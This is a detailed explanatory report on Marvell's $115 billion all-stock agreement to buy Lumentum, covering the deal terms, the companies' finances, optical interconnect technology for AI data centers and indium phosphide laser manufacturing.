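# Marvell's $115 Billion Agreement to Buy Lumentum

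## The two companies and what they agreed

On 2 November 2026 Marvell Technology, an American company that designs chips for data centers, agreed to buy Lumentum, an American maker of lasers and other parts that carry data as light. Marvell would pay entirely in its own shares. In their joint announcement, Marvell and Lumentum (2026) put Lumentum's enterprise value (the value of its shares plus its debt, minus its cash) at $115 billion. They expect to close the deal in the first half of 2028 if regulators and both companies' shareholders approve it.

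Marvell would pay for Lumentum entirely in stock, so it would not need to raise cash for the purchase. It would issue 4.5 new shares to Lumentum's owners for each Lumentum share, and the old Lumentum shares would cease to exist. Lumentum's owners would then hold about 33% of the combined company, including its chip business, and Marvell's current owners would hold about 67%. The value of what Lumentum's owners receive would depend on Marvell's share price in 2028.

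Both companies have grown because of spending on AI data centers. A large AI data center holds thousands of processors that constantly pass data to one another. The industry calls these processors XPUs, a term that covers both the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to many customers and the chips that a single customer orders for its own use. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that run very large cloud and AI data centers. Marvell designs some XPUs to order, and both Marvell and Lumentum sell parts for the links between processors.

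### Marvell

Marvell is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips but owns no chip factories (fabs). According to Marvell's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the year to 31 January 2026, independent factories called foundries make the chips, and subcontractors, mostly in Taiwan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore and China, package and test them. Marvell avoids the cost of building and running plants, but it has to secure other companies' capacity well ahead, with firm orders up to 26 weeks before delivery and long-term reservations at some foundries.

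Three of Marvell's product lines matter for this deal. The first is custom chips. A customer brings a specification for its own AI processor, and Marvell supplies ready-made circuit blocks and the engineering to turn the specification into a working chip. The second is network switches, the chips that direct traffic between servers. The third is the electronics at the two ends of a link, especially digital signal processors (DSPs), which shape a signal before it leaves and repair it when it arrives. These electronics also include smaller chips around the DSP: a driver that feeds the laser, and an amplifier that boosts the faint current from the light detector at the far end. Marvell's long list of interconnect products includes optical circuits built on silicon and chips that drive lasers, but no lasers.

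Marvell's revenue in that fiscal year was $8.19 billion, of which $6.10 billion, or 74%, came from data centers. Two years earlier, data centers made up 40% of its $5.51 billion in revenue. All of the company's growth since then came from data centers. Revenue from the rest of the business, which sells to telecom carriers, office networks and makers of consumer devices, fell from $3.29 billion to $2.09 billion, partly because Marvell sold its automotive networking unit in August 2025. Marvell told shareholders in a 2026 letter that its data center revenue had been only about $200 million ten years before.

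One distributor accounted for 37% of Marvell's revenue and one direct customer for another 14%. Marvell calls them "Distributor A" and "Customer A", so outsiders cannot tell from these figures how much any one hyperscaler buys. The company had 7,480 employees at the end of January 2026, about half of them in the Americas.

### Lumentum

Lumentum, based in San Jose, California, does its own manufacturing. According to its *Corporate Overview*, it designs and makes photonics, devices that produce, steer or detect light, for telecom, office and data center networks. Its most important products for this deal are laser chips, which it makes from compound semiconductors such as indium phosphide instead of the silicon used in ordinary chips. It also builds transceivers, modules that turn electrical signals into light for a fiber and back, and optical circuit switches, which steer light from one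 fiber to another without converting it to electricity. A smaller part of its catalogue has little to do with AI. According to Morningstar's *Lumentum Holdings Inc*, the company supplies industrial lasers for precision manufacturing and sensing parts for facial recognition.

Lumentum began as the communications and commercial optics unit of JDSU. Lightwave's *Viavi Solutions, Lumentum begin life as JDSU is no more* counts JDSU among the top companies of its day in optical communications and test equipment. On 1 August 2015, JDSU split in two. The test-equipment half became Viavi Solutions, and the optics unit became Lumentum. Lumentum (2015) announced that its shares would start trading on the Nasdaq on 4 August. In 2023, Lumentum bought Cloud Light, a transceiver maker, just as hyperscalers began to order more transceivers for AI.

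The orders have since grown very fast. Lumentum's revenue for the fiscal year that ended on 27 June 2026 was $3.01 billion, up 83% from $1.65 billion, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*. Two thirds of it came from components and one third from systems. Pulse 2.0's *Lumentum Cloud Transceiver Revenue Jumps More Than 173%* attributes about 78% of the $889 million rise in components revenue to laser chips and laser assemblies. That is roughly $690 million, or half of the whole company's growth. Average prices rose only modestly, so most of the increase came from shipping many more lasers. Revenue from transceivers for cloud customers grew faster in percentage terms, and optical circuit switches, a newer product, added over $90 million.

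Morningstar's profile lists 13,757 employees at Lumentum, nearly twice Marvell's number, for a little over a third of Marvell's annual revenue. That is about $220,000 of revenue per employee at Lumentum and $1.1 million at Marvell. Much of the gap arises because Lumentum employs the workers who make its lasers, while Marvell designs chips and relies on foundries and subcontractors to employ the factory workers. Buying Lumentum would give Marvell a large manufacturing workforce, which it has so far chosen not to have.

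### Recent size, and two ways of counting profit

The companies' fiscal calendars differ, so their results look further apart in time than they are. Marvell's third quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on 31 October 2026, about a month after Lumentum's first quarter of fiscal 2027. Marvell's revenue for the quarter was $3.16 billion, up 52% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Marvell Q3 Revenue Hits Record $3.16 Billion* (2026). Lumentum's was $1.26 billion, up 136.5%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026). Lumentum's sales were therefore about 40% of Marvell's and growing faster.

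Profit is harder to compare because each company publishes two versions. One follows GAAP, the generally accepted accounting principles that American listed companies must use. The other, non-GAAP profit, adjusts the official figure, usually by leaving out share-based pay and the accounting costs of past acquisitions. For the same quarter, SmartArena's *Lumentum v prvom fiškálnom štvrťroku viac než zdvojnásobil tržby* (2026) gives Lumentum's profit as $360.3 million under GAAP and $461.1 million after adjustment, a difference of 28%. The gap was wider at Marvell, which reported $0.75 a share under GAAP and $1.11 after adjustment.

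Some adjustments to GAAP profit are reasonable. Marvell's GAAP profit fell by about 64% from the year before in a quarter when its revenue rose by half. The Chinese-language report 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (2026) explains that the earlier quarter included a one-time gain of $1.83 billion from selling a business. Excluding that gain gives a better comparison of how the chips were selling. Excluding share-based pay is harder to justify, since it recurs every quarter and existing shareholders bear it through dilution. The distinction matters for this deal because the companies' promise that it would raise Marvell's earnings per share in the first year after closing refers to non-GAAP earnings.

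### From Inphi to the signing

Marvell gained much of its position in optical links by acquisition. In October 2020 it announced the purchase of Inphi, a designer of chips for high-speed fiber connections, for about $10 billion in cash and shares. Lightwave's *Marvell closes Inphi acquisition* (2021) reports that the deal closed in 2021, ahead of plan, largely because the Chinese regulator approved it sooner than Marvell had expected. Marvell moved its legal home from Bermuda to the United States as part of the deal. Inphi's chief executive, Ford Tamer, joined Marvell's board, and its co-founder Loi Nguyen took charge of optical and copper connectivity. Inphi is the natural precedent for judging how Marvell handles a large purchase, though Lumentum costs more than ten times as much and the purchase includes factories.

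The next step was more speculative, because Celestial AI had almost no revenue when Marvell completed its purchase of the company on 2 February 2026. Celestial's "Photonic Fabric" is a small chip that carries data by light between processors, both within a rack of servers and between racks. Marvell paid about $1.3 billion in cash and issued about 24.5 million shares, and it may owe more if Celestial's revenue reaches set targets by fiscal 2029. Marvell (2026) expects the first sales in the second half of its fiscal 2028, roughly August 2027 to January 2028, and a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of fiscal 2029. On 10 February, Marvell completed the much smaller purchase of XConn, which designs switches for connecting processors and memory.

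After these purchases, Marvell had the electronics for an optical link and a new way to bring light close to the processor, but it still had no laser business.

On Wednesday 28 October 2026, Bloomberg broke the news that Marvell was in advanced talks to buy Lumentum. According to Morningstar's *Marvell Shares Fall on Report of Talks to Acquire Lumentum* (2026), a Dow Jones story from that evening, Marvell's shares had closed at $251.65, nearly triple their price at the start of the year. In after-hours trading they fell 9.3%, while Lumentum's rose 13%. The companies treat that day's closing prices as "unaffected", meaning the last before talk of a deal moved them. At those prices, Lumentum was worth about $83 billion and Marvell about $221 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Marvell Holds Advanced Talks to Acquire Lumentum, Bloomberg Reports* (2026), which took the figures from Bloomberg.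 No offer price was public yet.

Two days later Liu (2026), in *Why Marvell's rumored Lumentum buy may be hard to pull off*, described the purchase as Marvell's largest ever and thought an announcement could come within a week if no other technology giant stepped in. The companies announced the deal on the Monday. Both had lost value by then. Dina (2026), in *Marvell to buy Nvidia-backed Lumentum in a $115bn all-stock deal*, cites Bloomberg figures of about $76 billion for Lumentum and $172.2 billion for Marvell at Friday's close. The $115 billion in the announcement is based on the higher prices of 28 October, so it was already out of date when the companies published it.

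### Rank and leadership

According to Bloomberg data, the agreement is the largest deal of 2026 by equity value, which counts a company's shares but not its debt or cash. It is also the largest technology deal ever, excluding the merger of SpaceX and xAI, two companies that Elon Musk controlled. CBS News' *Marvell Technology to buy Lumentum in $115 billion AI connectivity deal* (2026) calls it "one of the biggest tech industry deals ever", which is a safer claim because such rankings change with the measure used and the day's share price.

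Reuters put the equity value at $102.54 billion, a figure Dina also gives. The share count, rather than Lumentum's debt, probably explains much of the $12 billion difference between that and the enterprise value. At the announced value of $1,132 per Lumentum share, the Reuters figure corresponds to about 90.6 million shares, close to the number implied by Lumentum's market value before the talks became public. A full count would also include shares that Lumentum has promised but not yet issued, such as staff awards, as the companies' 33% ownership figure does.

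Matt Murphy, Marvell's chairman and chief executive, would keep both posts in the combined company. Three Lumentum directors, including its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, would join Marvell's seven-member board. If all seven current members stay, Lumentum's directors would hold three of ten seats, slightly less than its shareholders' stake in the combined company. The announcement does not mention an executive role for Hurlston or specify who would run the laser factories.

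## How optical links work and why they are replacing copper

Marvell and Lumentum make different parts of the same products, such as the pluggable transceiver, a finger-length metal module that slides into a socket at the front of a server or switch.

### One bit's path through a transceiver

When an AI processor sends data to a switch in another rack, the data first reaches the edge of the processor over hundreds of slow connections. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) puts their speed at about 4 Gb/s (billion bits per second) each. A circuit called a SerDes, short for serializer/deserializer, then merges them into a few fast lanes. The newest modules use 200 Gb/s lanes with a code called PAM4, in which each pulse has one of four voltages and so carries two bits. Lumentum makes none of the parts for this stage, which Marvell designs when the chip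 is one of its custom XPUs or its own switches.

The pulse then crosses the circuit board to the module's socket along a strip of copper called a trace, which neither company makes. Most of the signal loss happens over this short distance. Kohli and Teissier put the loss at 22 decibels (dB) for a 200 Gb/s lane. Every 10 dB cuts the power to a tenth, so about 0.6% is left after 22 dB.

Inside the module, the DSP receives this faint, smeared pulse, works out which of the four voltages was sent, and produces a clean copy. The DSP is Marvell's main product for optical links. Marvell says its Ara chip handles eight lanes of 200 Gb/s, enough for a 1.6 Tb/s (trillion bits per second) module. A driver, which Marvell also sells, then raises the voltage enough to operate the modulator.

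The laser supplies a steady beam, and the modulator turns it into pulses by letting more or less light through. Lumentum makes both. In one common type, the Mach-Zehnder modulator, the beam splits into two paths and joins up again. A voltage on one path delays its light slightly, so the two halves reinforce or cancel each other. Marvell also makes modulators, as part of its silicon optical circuits. Converge Digest reported that Marvell was shipping these circuits at 400 Gb/s, sending samples at 800 Gb/s and designing a version for 1.6 Tb/s. Silicon is a very poor light source, so the circuits still need a laser made from another material.

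The light then enters the fiber, which neither company supplies as part of the module. Kohli and Teissier put the fiber's loss at less than 0.3 dB per kilometer. At that rate, the light could travel more than 70 km before losing as much power as the electrical pulse lost on the way to the edge of its board.

At the far end, a photodiode turns the light into a tiny current. Lumentum's business includes light detectors, and the chiplet Marvell acquired with Celestial AI also contains photodiodes. A transimpedance amplifier then turns the current into a usable voltage, and a second DSP recovers the bits. Marvell makes both. The signal crosses one more copper trace to the receiving chip, which may be a Marvell switch. Marvell's products therefore cover nearly all of the electronics in the link and Lumentum's cover the optics, with some overlap in modulators and detectors.

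### Four distances

The industry sorts links into four types by how far they reach, and Marvell and Lumentum use the same names to describe the deal. Scale-across links connect data centers. Scale-out links connect racks or servers within a data center. Scale-up links connect processors that work as one machine, and scale-in links run inside a single chip package.

More data moves over shorter distances. On the investor call of 2 November 2026, management said that scale-out links carry ten times the bandwidth of scale-across links, that scale-up links carry ten times more again, and that scale-in should bring another tenfold increase, according to 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)千亿美元收购电话会* (2026). Independent figures for all four are hard to find, but the step from scale-out to scale-up looks about right. Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated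 Optics*, give 1.6 Tb/s per GPU for scale-out and over 12.8 Tb/s for scale-up, a ratio of at least eight. They work for Lightmatter, which sells optical links for chip packages, so they have an interest in large scale-up networks.

| Link | What it connects | Typical length | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-across | Data centers | 2 km to over 1,000 km | About a tenth of scale-out, by the companies' estimate |
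| Scale-out | Racks and servers | Up to hundreds of meters | 1.6 Tb/s per GPU |
| Scale-up | Processors working as one machine | 0.3 to 30 m | Over 12.8 Tb/s per GPU |
| Scale-in | Chips in one package | Millimeters to centimeters | About ten times scale-up, by the companies' forecast |

This pattern comes from how engineers divide up an AI model. A large model does not fit on one processor, so they split even a single layer across several, which must exchange partial results many times for each piece of text. Many recent models also use a "mixture of experts", in which each word fragment goes to a few of many specialized sub-networks, often on different processors. Bernadskiy and colleagues cite a measurement in which this traffic took 47% of the time for one pass through the model, even over a fast scale-up network. Groups of processors that are farther apart exchange less data and can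 tolerate longer delays. Kohli and Teissier estimate that scale-up accounts for more than 80% of a data center's bandwidth during training.

Delay also limits the length of scale-up links. Bernadskiy and colleagues give a delay of 100 to 250 nanoseconds for scale-up and 2 to 10 microseconds for scale-out. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through a meter of fiber, so 30 meters of fiber alone adds about 150 nanoseconds.

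Light already carries the longer links. *Coherent Optics* (Berger, 2026), a presentation by a Marvell vice president, describes three classes of 1.6 Tb/s link for scale-across, with ranges of 2 to 20 km, 20 to 120 km and more than 1,000 km. All three use coherent optics, which encode data in the timing of the light wave as well as its strength. Marvell's 2017 module used 4.5 watts for every 100 Gb/s, and its 2026 module uses less than 2. Engineers usually state this as energy per bit, in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Two watts per 100 Gb/s is 20 pJ per bit, which is acceptable between buildings because there are few links.

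Pluggable optics use far too much power for scale-up. Bernadskiy and colleagues calculate that a GPU with 14.4 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth would need 72 watts for its links at 5 pJ per bit and 288 watts at 20 pJ. At 20 pJ, the links for a rack of 72 such GPUs would need about 21 kilowatts. Nvidia, which used copper instead of pluggable optics in its 120-kilowatt rack, said in 2024 that the optics would have taken 20 kilowatts.

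### Why faster copper is shorter copper

A copper wire loses more of a signal as the frequency rises, for two reasons. High-frequency current crowds into the surface of the metal, which raises the resistance roughly with the square root of the frequency. The insulation around the wire also absorbs energy, roughly in proportion to the frequency. For a wire of length *L* and a signal of frequency *f*, the loss in decibels is approximately

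$$\text{loss} = L\,(a\sqrt{f} + b f)$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the metal and the insulation.

The frequency that matters most is the Nyquist frequency, which for PAM4 is a quarter of the data rate. Connector Supplier's *Replacing Printed Wiring with Engineered Cable Solutions for High-Speed Applications* gives 26.56 GHz for a 100 Gb/s lane, and ALLPCB gives 53.125 GHz for a 200 Gb/s lane. Both lanes run slightly above their nominal speed to leave room for error correction. Doubling the frequency raises the first term of the formula by 41% and the second by 100%. If the receiver can tolerate the same total loss, the cable has to shrink to between 50% and 71% of its old length.

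The Ethernet standard for 100 Gb/s lanes supports passive copper cables, which contain no chips, up to at least 2 meters long. The formula therefore predicts a reach of 1.0 to 1.4 meters at 200 Gb/s. Bernadskiy and colleagues put the actual reach at about 1 meter, Kohli and Teissier put it just below that, and Connector Tips gives 1 meter as the maximum. The reach is at the low end of the prediction partly because absorption in the insulation matters more at these frequencies. The boards and connectors at both ends also lose more of the signal, which leaves less of the shared loss budget for the cable. According to ALLPCB, the 200 Gb/s standard allows 40 dB of loss between the two chips, so the receiver must be able to read a signal that has lost 99.99% of its power.

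At 400 Gb/s per lane the frequency doubles again, and Bernadskiy and colleagues expect copper cables to reach tens of centimeters. Circuit-board traces lose more signal than cables do, and *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026) puts their reach at tens of centimeters once a lane sends more than 100 billion pulses a second, which a 200 Gb/s lane already does.

Copper links also have a timing problem. A fast copper lane sends each signal as opposite voltages on a pair of wires, and the two voltages have to arrive together. IEEE 802's *The Case for 36 dB C2M Insertion Loss at 200G*, a 2023 proposal to the Ethernet standards committee, reports that small timing mismatches already cause trouble at 100 Gb/s when a cable replaces the traces inside a switch. Twisting or bending the cable during installation can cause such a mismatch. At 200 Gb/s each pulse lasts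 9.4 trillionths of a second, so the same mismatch does more harm.

Engineers who keep the lanes slow and add more of them run out of room. At 200 Gb/s per lane, a processor with 14.4 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth needs 72 lanes, 36 in each direction. Doubling that bandwidth would take 144. The lanes leave through the edges of the chip package, where memory chips also take up space. Cables also fill the rack. Kohli and Teissier count over 5,000 copper cables in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, totaling 3.2 km. The average cable is therefore about 64 cm long, more than half the maximum.

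### Moving the optics toward the chip

Copper can carry a fast signal only a short distance, so the optics have to move closer to the processor. The industry has several designs for this, and those that place the optics closer shorten the copper path but are harder to repair.

A pluggable module sits at the edge of the board, typically 10 to 30 cm from the chip. When its laser fails, one link goes down, and a technician can replace the module while the rest of the machine keeps running. The drawback is the energy the electronics need to correct the signal after it crosses the board. A variant called linear pluggable optics (LPO) removes the DSP from the module and has the SerDes in the processor or switch correct the signal instead. The signal still travels over the same copper path, and failed modules are replaced the same way.

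Near-packaged optics (NPO) put an optical engine, a small unit with the modulators and detectors, on the board right beside the chip package. This shortens the copper path to a few centimeters. Some designs keep the laser in a separate module at the front panel, where a technician can replace it like a pluggable transceiver. Others put the laser inside the optical engine. If that laser fails, a technician has to open the machine and replace the engine, but not the expensive processor.

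Co-packaged optics (CPO) put the optical engine in the same package as the chip, so the copper path is only millimeters to perhaps two centimeters long. Lasers age faster in heat, and AI processors run hot, so the usual design puts the laser in an external module at the front panel. The module sends steady light through a fiber to the package, where modulators encode the data. If a laser fails, every lane it feeds goes down, but a technician can replace the laser. If a modulator or a fiber connection inside the package fails, the owner may have to replace the whole package.

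| Design | Copper path to the optics | Energy per bit, Kohli and Teissier | Energy per bit, Bernadskiy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copper cable, for comparison | Copper all the way, up to about 1 m | 5 pJ | About 5 pJ |
| Pluggable module with DSP | 10–30 cm | 13.5 pJ | 21 pJ |
| Linear pluggable module | 10–30 cm | 10 pJ | 13 pJ |
| Near-packaged optics | A few cm | No figure | No figure |
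| Co-packaged optics, external laser | Millimeters to about 2 cm | About 8 pJ | 12 pJ |

Both sets of figures include the SerDes in the processor or switch. They differ mainly because Bernadskiy and colleagues assume slower lanes and a module that uses more power. Kohli and Teissier also argue for a particular technology, VCSELs, which are small lasers that shine upward from the surface of a chip and need no separate modulator. In both papers, co-packaged optics use about 40% less energy than an ordinary pluggable module, but only 20% less than the linear module in one paper and 8% less in the other. Most of the saving therefore comes from removing the module's DSP, which a pluggable design can also do. Near-packaged optics probably fall between the linear module and co-packaged optics.

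This matters for Marvell because the DSP is the part it sells into today's modules. Kohli and Teissier call it the most expensive single device in a pluggable transceiver. The DSP also adds delay, which is a problem in scale-up networks because every processor has to wait for the slowest message. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* calls DSPs unacceptable there for that reason. Every optical design needs a light source, and nearly all use a laser. As optics move toward the chip, Marvell could lose DSP sales on each link while Lumentum keeps the laser sales. Marvell would still have drivers, amplifiers, switches and custom chips to sell, but the risk to its DSP sales is a stronger reason for it to want a laser business than anything in the announcement.

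The early reliability data on co-packaged optics are good. Kohli and Teissier report tests by Meta and Broadcom in which co-packaged engines ran for more than a million device-hours without a brief loss of the link. Meta also found that links ran about five times as long between failures as with pluggable modules. Each 0.8 Tb/s engine had fewer than 66 failures per billion hours that a technician could not fix. At that rate, a data center with 1,000 of Broadcom's 51.2 Tb/s switches, each with the capacity of 64 such engines, would have up to 37 unrepairable failures a year, or about one every ten days. Whether this is better than many more failed modules depends on the cost of each package.

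Yi and Wilkerson (2026), in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, think the industry has paid too much attention to energy per bit and too little to the drawbacks of putting optics inside the package. Optics placed there share the processor's heat, and the owner can't upgrade them without replacing the processor. Manufacturing losses also multiply. If a package combines four parts and 95% of each part are good, only about 81% of the finished packages work. Yi and Wilkerson suggest placing the optics near the package as a compromise, which is the idea behind NPO.

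### Celestial AI's version

Marvell already owns one design for co-packaged optics, Celestial AI's 16 Tb/s chiplet (a small chip packaged with others). Lightwave's *Marvell’s Celestial AI deal broadens its data center opportunity funnel* lists the chiplet's SerDes, drivers, modulators, photodiodes and amplifiers, but no laser. One of the largest hyperscalers has chosen the chiplet for its next scale-up system and plans to put it in its custom XPUs and switches.

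Most co-packaged designs bring light to the edge of the processor, but Celestial's longer-term plan is to bring it to any point on the chip. Its Photonic Fabric is meant to do this by stacking the optics and the processor, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Marvell Looks to Acquire Celestial AI*. The links would no longer have to fit along the crowded edges, but the optics would sit in the hottest place in the machine. Marvell says the technology stays stable there. Murphy also says it is more than twice as power-efficient as copper, which would mean under 2.5 pJ per bit if copper needs 5.

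These figures come from the seller. LightCounting, a market research firm that Lightwave quotes, thinks the version that sits beneath the processor is years away from production and expects the first product to be an optical chiplet beside an ordinary XPU.

### Optical circuit switches

An ordinary switch converts incoming light to electricity, reads the address on each packet of data, and converts the packet back to light on its way out. An optical circuit switch (OCS) avoids the power use and delay of both conversions by redirecting the light, often with tiny movable mirrors. The same switch also works with later, faster transceivers because it doesn't decode the signal.

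An OCS cannot read packet addresses. It holds a path open between two points until software moves a mirror, which takes far longer than forwarding a packet. It therefore suits traffic that follows the same route for a long time, such as traffic from a training job that runs for weeks on the same racks. It can also route around a failed rack without anyone moving cables.

In March 2026 Marvell and Lumentum showed their products working together at OFC, an optical networking conference in Los Angeles. The rack held Lumentum's R300 optical circuit switch, two kinds of Marvell 1.6 Tb/s DSP, and a Marvell module for links between data centers, with Marvell software monitoring the connections (Marvell, 2026). The companies gave no measurements of delay or power, so the demonstration showed little more than that the products work together. An optical circuit switch is also easy to combine with other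 equipment because it handles all light the same way. The main requirement is that enough light gets through for the receiver to read.

### Do these designs need a single owner?

Marvell and Lumentum call their technical argument for the merger "extreme co-design". They argue that the industry is moving from separate modules to integrated optics, which require engineers to design the electrical and optical parts together. The combined company would sell complete, pretested links. On the investor call, Murphy said that customers get the full benefit only when one company has all of these technologies.

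In an ordinary transceiver, the DSP separates the electrical side from the optical side. It cleans up the signal from the board before passing it on, so each supplier can design to a published specification without knowing much about the others' parts. Without the DSP, the flaws of every part add up. The processor's SerDes has to correct in advance for the behavior of a particular driver and modulator, and a slightly weak laser leaves less margin for the other parts. Bernadskiy and colleagues list joint design with the host chip as a requirement for both linear modules and co-packaged optics.

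Heat makes the parts depend on each other even more. Many co-packaged designs use microring modulators, tiny loops of silicon that respond to one color of light. That color shifts as the silicon warms, so each ring needs a heater and a control circuit to keep it matched to the laser. Engineers who controlled the processor, the ring and the laser could choose a laser that tolerates more drift, or a brighter one that lets the receiver use less power. They could also quickly decide who has to fix a package that fails its tests, while separate suppliers may argue about that for months.

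But Marvell and Lumentum have already collaborated on design as separate companies. In 2025 they demonstrated a 450 Gb/s link that combined a Lumentum laser and modulator with Marvell electronics, which required close work across the company boundary that the merger is meant to remove. Lumentum presented the link as a step toward 3.2 Tb/s transceivers, which would be twice as fast as the newest modules.

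Standards also help optical links spread. The IEEE's P802.3dj project defines 200 Gb/s lanes over both copper and fiber, for distances of up to 40 km, according to Converge Digest. For links between data centers, Berger's presentation credits standards from an industry group, the OIF, with driving the market for pluggable coherent modules. The UCIe standard covers connections between chiplets inside a package, and the start-up Ayar Labs uses it so that its optical chiplet can work with other companies' processors. Yi and Wilkerson want more standards of this kind because, they argue, without them every co-packaged design is a one-off and adoption slows.

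The need for a single owner also depends on where the laser sits. An external laser delivers steady light of a given color and power through a fiber, which a short specification can describe. Lumentum already ships parts for co-packaged scale-out switches as an independent company, and Nvidia is among its customers for the technology. A laser inside the optical engine shares the engine's heat, space and manufacturing yield, so designing the two together helps more. According to 华尔街见闻's *如何看“NPO vs CPO”？*, some of Lumentum's NPO customers other than Nvidia have chosen internal lasers of 120 to 150 milliwatts. Lumentum expects to ship these later than its external lasers.

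Broadcom, which makes its own lasers, was early with co-packaged switches. Nvidia has them too, but buys its lasers. Hsiao (2026), in *Marvell pays up for Lumentum, 33 times forward earnings, to match Broadcom*, notes that the purchase would make Marvell one of the few suppliers of both the electrical and the optical side, and so a more direct rival to Broadcom. Owning both sides may make the work faster or cheaper, but Nvidia's example shows that co-packaged optics can reach the market without it.

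The timing also weakens the argument, because the deal would close in the first half of 2028 at the earliest and the two companies have to run separately until then. Lumentum expects its first large NPO and scale-up CPO shipments between late 2027 and late 2028. Engineers will have to finish those designs before the companies can merge, so a shared owner could only help with the next generation.

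### How far adoption has got

By late 2026, optics had taken over scale-across and most of scale-out, while scale-up links inside the rack still mainly used copper. Pluggable modules account for most of the optical business. In August 2026, Lumentum reported record shipments of 800 Gb/s modules and had started producing 1.6 Tb/s modules, according to 鲍's *Lumentum电话会*. That month, Hurlston said the company's results reflected "the early stages of this transition", according to Semiconductor Today.

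Co-packaged optics have begun to ship for scale-out switches. Lumentum gave a schedule for other uses in August, which 华尔街见闻 reported from a note by Citi analysts. NPO links between racks would come first, in the fourth quarter of 2027, and CPO links inside the rack would follow in the second half of 2028, for machines that customers would deploy in 2029. Lumentum also expects demand for its most powerful lasers, which supply light to co-packaged optics, to start rising in the second half of 2027. Its largest CPO customer is also evaluating NPO for some new uses, so the final mix of the two designs is undecided.

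On 2 November, the day of the merger announcement, Lumentum said it had won a second large order for NPO and CPO parts, which it expects to bring in more than $5 billion. That is about a year of Lumentum's revenue at its current rate. 24/7 Wall St. describes the order as purchase commitments, which are firmer than a forecast. Lumentum did not name the customer when it announced the order on the call, and neither company gave delivery dates there. Hurlston called the order proof of the merger's logic. It is good evidence that a large customer has committed to optics close to the chip, but weaker evidence for the merger, since Lumentum won the order on its own.

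Murphy told investors on the same call that the move to optical scale-up "is already here". That is true of orders and design decisions, but Lumentum's shipments for use inside the rack are about two years away. Huawei has gone further than other companies, linking 384 AI processors into a single scale-up system entirely with pluggable optical modules. It accepted the high power use to build a larger machine.

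### How long copper could last

The limit on copper's reach, which the companies call a "copper wall", has moved before. Semiconductor Engineering's *Achieving Reliable 2m+ DAC Connectivity For AI Scale Networks With 224G PHY* describes tests of passive copper cables 2 meters or longer on 200 Gb/s-generation lanes, about double the usual estimate of their reach. The article promotes a particular SerDes design, and the engineers tested these longer cables on a validation board, where conditions are easier than in a full rack. Even so, a better SerDes can evidently recover some of the reach lost at higher frequencies.

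Chips that clean up the signal along a copper cable extend its reach to 3 meters at 200 Gb/s, according to Kohli and Teissier, which is enough to reach a neighboring rack. By their figures, the chips add 1.1 pJ per bit to the 5 pJ a passive cable uses. The total of about 6 pJ is less than the 8 pJ they give for today's co-packaged optics. They write that such cables usually consume more than optical links, but their figures support this only for newer optical designs, such as the VCSELs they favor.

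Engineers are also still developing 400 Gb/s copper lanes. *Advanced 400G-SerDes Modulations and Equalizers for GPU Cluster in AI Era* (2026) simulates such lanes with three methods of signal repair, and describes designs that use coaxial cable to bypass the circuit board. It also discusses codes with six or eight voltage levels instead of four. Eight levels carry three bits per pulse, which lowers the frequency by a third, but the levels are closer together, so noise causes errors more easily. Nvidia's sixth-generation NVLink, its scale-up connection, already supports up to 400 Gb/s per lane. Copper links also cost less than optical ones and have no lasers that can fail.

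None of this solves the shortage of space, and thicker or more numerous cables make it worse. The strongest reason to expect optics in scale-up networks is that customers may want to connect more processors than copper can reach. Kohli and Teissier report that Google and Huawei each plan systems of more than 9,000 processors. Bernadskiy and colleagues calculate that a scale-up network with eight times the capability would train a very large mixture-of-experts model 2.7 times as fast as an electrical design. They modeled their employer's own product, so the real gain may well be smaller. If most customers need only one or two racks, copper could keep much of the scale-up market into the 2030s.

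Marvell has some protection if the transition from copper to optical links is slow. It sells DSPs for copper cables, and its packaging designs combine copper and optical links. Lumentum's lasers have no use in a copper link, so a slow transition would mainly hurt Lumentum's business.

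## Indium phosphide lasers and the shortage of them

Marvell's silicon optical circuits need a laser made from another material, usually indium phosphide (InP), and customers want far more of these lasers than the few makers can supply.

### Why silicon emits light poorly

A semiconductor emits a photon, a particle of light, when an electron drops from a higher band of energies into an empty place, called a hole, in a lower band. The photon carries away the energy the electron loses but almost no momentum, so the electron can emit one easily only if its own momentum hardly changes. In InP the lowest-energy electrons have the same momentum as the holes, which physicists call a direct band gap. In silicon the two differ by over a thousand times the momentum of a photon, so a vibration of the crystal has to absorb the difference at the same instant, which rarely happens. With the same numbers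 of electrons and holes, InP emits light more than ten thousand times as fast as silicon, where most electrons lose their energy as heat before they can emit light.

The size of the energy gap, *E*, sets the color of the light:

$$\lambda\ (\text{nanometers}) \approx \frac{1240}{E\ (\text{electronvolts})}$$

Pure InP has a band gap of 1.35 electronvolts and emits at about 920 nanometers (nm). Most links inside data centers use 1,310 nm, which needs a band gap of 0.95 electronvolts. Engineers get this smaller gap by growing thin layers with added gallium, arsenic or aluminum on top of an InP wafer. The atoms in these layers have nearly the same spacing as those in the wafer, so the crystal continues without a break. Silicon atoms are about 7% closer together than those in InP, so layers grown directly on silicon develop defects, which waste energy and shorten the laser's life.

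### From crystal to finished laser

Manufacturing starts with the substrate, the bare wafer. A supplier melts InP at about 1,060°C, cools it slowly into a single crystal, saws it into wafers, and polishes them. Large, flawless wafers are hard to make because phosphorus boils out of the melt unless the vessel holds it at roughly 27 times atmospheric pressure, and because the finished crystal is brittle. Size matters a great deal because a 6-inch wafer has four times the area of a 3-inch wafer and goes through the same number of steps.

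The laser maker then puts the wafer in a reactor, where hot gases deposit the light-emitting layers. Each layer is 5 to 10 nm thick, and an error of less than a nanometer shifts the laser's wavelength. If the temperature or gas flow varies across the wafer, some of the lasers will emit light at the wrong wavelength.

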